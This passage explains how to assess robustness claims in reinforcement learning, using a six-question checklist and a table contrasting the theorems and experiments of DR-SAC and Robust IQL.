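The theory again does not fully cover the tested method. Qiao and colleagues prove that the learned value is a lower bound on performance after small changes, measured by Wasserstein distance, if the set around each source record includes every next state possible on the target robot, but they acknowledge that the ensemble can't meet this condition. A weaker result limits how far the ensemble's worst case can overestimate the true next value, provided the learned model is accurate. With five models and a model error of 0.05 in total variation, that limit is 41 per cent of the largest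 possible return. They also say that such accuracy is hard to reach with little target data.

### How to read a robustness claim

Four of the questions that classify a threat also help to check a paper's claims: what the disturbance altered, when it acted, how large it could be (and in what units), and in which environment the score counted. A claim raises two more:

- What is the comparator: the best policy, the best robust policy, or another algorithm?
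- What did the learner know, such as the radius, the share of false records or which records were suspect?

All six questions need separate answers for the theorem and the experiment. The table lists both sets of answers for one paper from each literature.

| | DR-SAC: theorem | DR-SAC: experiment | Robust IQL: theorem | Robust IQL: experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered object | Transition probabilities | Physical parameters, observations, actions | Any field of a record | Any field, mostly one at a time |
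| Timing | After training | After training | Before training | Before training |
| Budget | KL radius at each state and action | For example, 20% change in engine power | Total corruption ζ | 30% of records in the main tests |
| Comparator | Best robust policy | SAC, RFQI and others | IQL trained on clean data | IQL, EDAC, behaviour cloning and others |
| Knowledge assumed | Nominal transitions and radius | Clean log; radius chosen for robustness | Optimal value function; good coverage | Corrupted log, with no labels for false records |
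| Scoring environment | Worst in the set | Each altered environment | Clean | Clean |

For DR-SAC, the two columns match only on timing. A claim that the agent is "robust within a KL radius of 0.5" would therefore combine the theorem's radius with evidence from a different kind of disturbance. The pendulum experiment does support the claim that DR-SAC outperformed SAC by 35 per cent when the pendulum's length changed by 20 per cent.

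The columns for Robust IQL match more closely, but the theorem compares it with the same type of learner trained on clean data. If that learner would have done poorly even with clean data, Robust IQL can have a small loss against it and still produce a poor policy. In the experiment, Robust IQL kept 83 per cent of its clean score on average across three simulated robots when 30 per cent of the records were randomly altered.
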